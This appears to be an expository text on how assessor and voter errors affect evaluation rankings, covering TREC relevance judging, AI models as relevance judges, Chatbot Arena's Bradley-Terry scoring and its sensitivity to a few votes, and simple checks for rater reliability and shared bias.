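Voorhees's assessors were all qualified for the work. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judges with three levels of expertise. Gold judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, silver judges were experts who had not, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Gold and silver judges ranked the systems similarly, but the bronze judges' ranking differed from the gold one. Swapping one expert for another is therefore safer than replacing experts with non-experts, as in the translation studies.

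The type of mistake matters too. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated assessors who make systematic errors and found that lenient assessors could greatly disrupt the ranking of search systems, while strict ones left it stable.

This is probably because most documents are irrelevant. Suppose 80 of 1,000 documents are relevant, about the same share as in the fourth TREC.

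| Invented assessor | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted | Share of accepted documents that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: rejects half of the relevant documents | 40 | 0 | 0 percent |
| Lenient: also accepts a tenth of the irrelevant ones | 80 | 92 | 53 percent |
| Careless: gets a tenth of each kind wrong | 72 | 92 | 56 percent |

The strict assessor marks fewer documents as relevant, but all of them are relevant. With the other two assessors, systems earn more than half of their credit for finding the wrong documents. An evaluator who worries only about assessors being too harsh may therefore overlook the more harmful error of marking irrelevant documents as relevant.

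Simulations can be made realistic by taking their error rates from people who judged the same documents. In the fourth TREC, one of the additional assessors rejected about half of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant and accepted about 5 percent of the rest. To imitate this assessor, a program reverses each original "relevant" judgment with probability 0.49 and each "irrelevant" one with probability 0.05, then ranks the systems again. It repeats this 1,000 times.

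*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that real disagreements depend strongly on how high the systems rank a document. A simulation that included this pattern predicted absolute scores much better than one that spread disagreements evenly, but it produced less stable rankings. How stable a ranking appears therefore depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the errors.

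*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment that marked documents as "relevant" at random, favouring those that many systems had found. The best systems looked like the worst, because they had succeeded by finding documents that the others missed. A judge who shares the typical system's idea of relevance could penalise an unusually good system for the same reason.

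### AI models as search assessors

Many search researchers now have AI models judge relevance, which replaces all the human assessors at once. In the 2024 TREC contest on search for AI-written answers, the AI assessor was more lenient than NIST's people (*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024)). Their judgments still ranked the 77 entries from 19 teams similarly, with a tau of 0.89.

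Much of that agreement came from systems that were easy to tell apart. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the weakest 15 of 75 systems, and tau fell to 0.84. One system scored 0.81 with the AI assessor but only 0.63 with people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which tau was about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. This means the AI and human rankings differed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs, so the AI assessor is a poor guide to which of the leading systems is best.

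Voorhees treats two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests the same figure as a minimum for replacing people. The AI assessors in *NormasTCU* reached a tau of only 0.79 to 0.87 for rankings based on a standard measure, the share of relevant documents among the first ten results.

An AI model that judges every item is also a single rater, so there are no other raters to dilute its preferences. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI judges may favour search systems built on language models.

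### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has chosen. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026)). Each visitor sees only a few of the models, and usually nobody else judges the same pair of answers.

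The leaderboard combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score s:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A beats B 60 percent of the time, its score is about 0.41 higher. If B also beats C 60 percent of the time, A is about 0.81 above C and should beat it 69 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The site then rescales the scores for display without changing their order.

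In this model, surprising votes have the most effect. If a strong chatbot has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak one, a win exceeds expectations by only 0.05, while a loss falls short by 0.95. One upset therefore cancels about 19 expected wins. A single visitor who prefers a weak model's answer, whether or not the preference is justified, can noticeably affect a close ranking.

### Careless and hostile votes

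Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models and replaced some with random votes or with votes for a model someone wanted to promote. They followed three models.

| Model | Original rank | 10 percent random votes | 10 percent hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
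| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes shouldn't favour any model. If 10 percent of votes become random, a 60 percent win rate falls to about 59 percent and a 40 percent rate rises to about 41, so the scores move closer together but mostly keep their order. The two five-place changes, one up and one down, probably depended on which votes the simulation happened to replace. Mid-table scores are close, and the three models together appeared in less than 10 percent of the comparisons. Hostile votes all push in the same direction, so they moved all three models up.

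When 1 percent of votes were random, only one of the three models changed rank, by two places. Zhao and colleagues don't know how many real visitors vote carelessly, so the 10 percent case shows what could happen and doesn't estimate the actual effect on the leaderboard.

Careless voters are also hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. If careful people agree this little, a filter based on agreement can't separate careless votes from sincere ones.

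As of late 2024, Chatbot Arena's safeguards included hidden model names, bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, filters for low-quality data, and a test that compares each user's votes with past voting patterns. The site also removed duplicates of the most common prompts. Zhao and colleagues still got a program past the bot detection, and it voted only for ties to avoid distorting the results.

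The daily limit restricts how much each rater can vote, although one person can use several addresses. None of these measures tests whether a voter can recognise a good answer, and the comparison with past votes could flag an honest person with unusual tastes.

### Two votes that changed the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

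1. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the leader's advantage over a close rival.
2. Remove the votes that contribute most.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model again and check whether the order has really changed.

The last step confirms every reversal, but the shortcut may miss even smaller sets. The table shows the results for human votes.

| Evaluation | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes |
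|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003 percent |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09 percent |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17 percent |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25 percent |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74 percent |

The top two models in Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. They swapped places when two votes were removed, in which visitors had preferred much weaker models to one of the two.

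When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1 percent of independent votes typically changes an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. The lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors for such small changes to reverse it that often. Removing 0.1 percent changed the leader in 3 percent of trials, which implies nearly the same figure. Researchers usually look for a lead of about two standard errors, so these two models were effectively tied.

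Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, which places one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place in this ranking. That is still very few, but any ranking with a cut-off can change after a small number of removals if a model is close to the cut-off.

The number of votes that must be removed to displace the top model depends more on its lead than on the total number of votes. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to displace the leader after excluding the second-placed model, and 63 after excluding the second to fifth models.

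Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose chatbot A wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against chatbot B, a lead of two standard errors. Removing 201 of A's wins, or 2 percent of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes, A needs only 501,000 wins for a lead of two standard errors, and removing 0.2 percent of the votes reverses it. A low percentage is therefore less alarming when the dataset is very large.

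This size effect explains only about a fourfold difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena, while the actual difference is nearly 800-fold. Huang and colleagues credit MT-bench's expert raters and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, with no near-tie at the top, and the data can't separate these explanations.

### Why search rankings look stable and the leaderboard does not

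| Evaluation | What changed | How the change was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth TREC | The assessor for each topic | At random | Average tau of 0.938 among 33 systems |
| NormasTCU | All judgments came from one person | Each person in turn | With one person, third place became ninth |
| Chatbot Arena | 1 percent of votes removed | At random | Same leader in 77 of 100 trials |
| Chatbot Arena | Two votes removed | To do the most damage | New leader |

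The results concern different parts of a ranking. Tau mostly reflects pairs that are easy to order, as it did in the translation contest, while Huang and colleagues tested only the pair that determined first place. TREC rankings also contain close pairs, since about 3 percent of pairs changed order when the assessors changed at random. Someone who chose the assessor for each topic to favour one system could almost certainly reverse more pairs.

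Deleting votes at random helps indicate whether a similar set of votes would produce the same leader. A worst-case search shows how few votes the result depends on, which is useful for someone who wants to inspect those votes or fears manipulation, but it doesn't show that the result is likely to change.

TREC's comparisons also overlap more, because one assessor judges all the systems on a topic, while an Arena voter judges only two models on one prompt. The leaderboard therefore compares models that faced different opponents and prompts and were judged by different voters.

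Voorhees replaced all of a person's judgments on a topic, while Huang and colleagues removed individual votes. One visitor may cast many votes and favour the same style each time, so removing a random 1 percent of voters could change the ranking more than removing a random 1 percent of votes. The public records that Zhao and colleagues used contain the prompt, the answers, the models and the vote, but not the voter, so nobody can use them to test the effect of removing all of one person's votes.

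### Four checks on the raters

An evaluator who records who rated what can run four simple checks. In this invented example, six raters each score 50 answers from chatbot A and 50 from chatbot B on a 1-to-5 scale. They have also taken a test with known answers.

| Rater | A's average minus B's | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 90 percent |
| 2 | +0.2 | 85 percent |
| 3 | +0.1 | 80 percent |
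| 4 | −0.1 | 75 percent |
| 5 | −0.2 | 60 percent |
| 6 | −0.2 | 55 percent |

On average, A leads by 0.13 points.

To leave out one rater at a time, delete all of Rater 1's scores, recalculate the lead, put the scores back and do the same for Rater 2, and so on. Without Rater 1, B leads by 0.04. Without any one of the others, A still leads by at least 0.12. This check answers whether the ranking depends on one person, and here it does. Removing a rater changes the lead by

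(rater's share × distance of the rater's own gap from the average gap) / (1 − rater's share)

When thousands of raters each cast a tiny share of the votes, no single rater can change the lead much, so passing this check is little evidence of how good the raters are.

The bootstrap resamples raters by drawing six names at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and averaging those raters' gaps. It repeats this thousands of times. A leads in 74 percent of the possible draws, B leads in 23 percent, and they tie in the rest. This estimates whether another group from the same pool would produce the same winner, and the evidence for A is weak. With only six raters, the method also understates the uncertainty a little. The multi-level bootstrap used on the chatbot safety ratings resamples the items too.

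To test whether weaker raters are affecting the result, an evaluator can choose a skill cut-off before looking at the results, remove everyone below it and recalculate. Without Raters 5 and 6, A's lead grows to 0.30. Removing any two raters would change the lead, so the evaluator should compare this result with those from removing other pairs. Of the 15 possible pairs, removing Raters 5 and 6 gives A its largest lead, which suggests that skill matters but does not prove it. The measure of skill must also be independent of the ratings, so agreement with the majority cannot be used. The MIT survey made a looser version of this check when it compared workers with verified experience to everyone else.

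To simulate error, an evaluator chooses a type and amount of error, changes the ratings accordingly, ranks the systems again and repeats the process. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, replacing a random tenth of them with random numbers from 1 to 5 leaves A ahead in more than 99 percent of runs. But errors that give B one extra point on a fifth of its answers put B ahead by 0.07 points. Each test shows only how much error of one kind the ranking can withstand without changing, so an evaluator should try errors that favor one system as well as random ones.

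In the example, A's lead easily passes the test of random error but fails the test that removes Rater 1. An evaluator who reported only the first result would make the lead seem more dependable than it is.

### A bias that every rater shares

None of the four checks can detect a bias that all the raters share. Each rater's gap is a sum:

rater's gap = true gap + shared bias + rater's own deviation

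If all six raters overrate A by 0.3 points because it sounds confident, B is actually better by 0.17 points. Leaving out raters, resampling them and dropping the weakest all change how much weight each person gets, but the weights still add up to one, so every average includes the full 0.3 points. Simulating error can show that a shared bias of 0.14 points would be enough to explain A's lead, but not whether the bias exists.

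Changing to another group of judges helps only if the new group makes different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different AI judges tended to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five was no better than the best single judge. It also cites a study in which the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time when twelve AI judges all chose the same answer. The voters may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the judges' unanimity was weak evidence of what a person would prefer.

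Raters' standards can also drift together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that Chatbot Arena's voters have become more demanding. This needn't change which of two answers wins, but it could increase the number of "both are bad" votes for a model that hasn't changed. Tracking fixed versions of models over many months can reveal such a drift because the models stay the same, just as rescoring old interviews could reveal drift among Zara's reviewers. Removing individual voters wouldn't reveal it.

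To measure a shared bias, the evaluator needs some judgments from a more trustworthy source. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines many AI judgments with a small set of human ones. In its simplest form, the method is

corrected average = average of all the cheap ratings + average of (trusted rating − cheap rating) on the items that have both

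In the example, experts could rescore a random sample of the answers. If A's lead on those answers is 0.3 points lower in the experts' scores than in the raters' scores, the corrected result puts B ahead by 0.17. The small sample adds its own standard error, so detecting a difference of this size takes a reasonable number of expert scores. The correction also depends on the experts being right. If they like A's confident tone as much as the raters do, the bias will remain.
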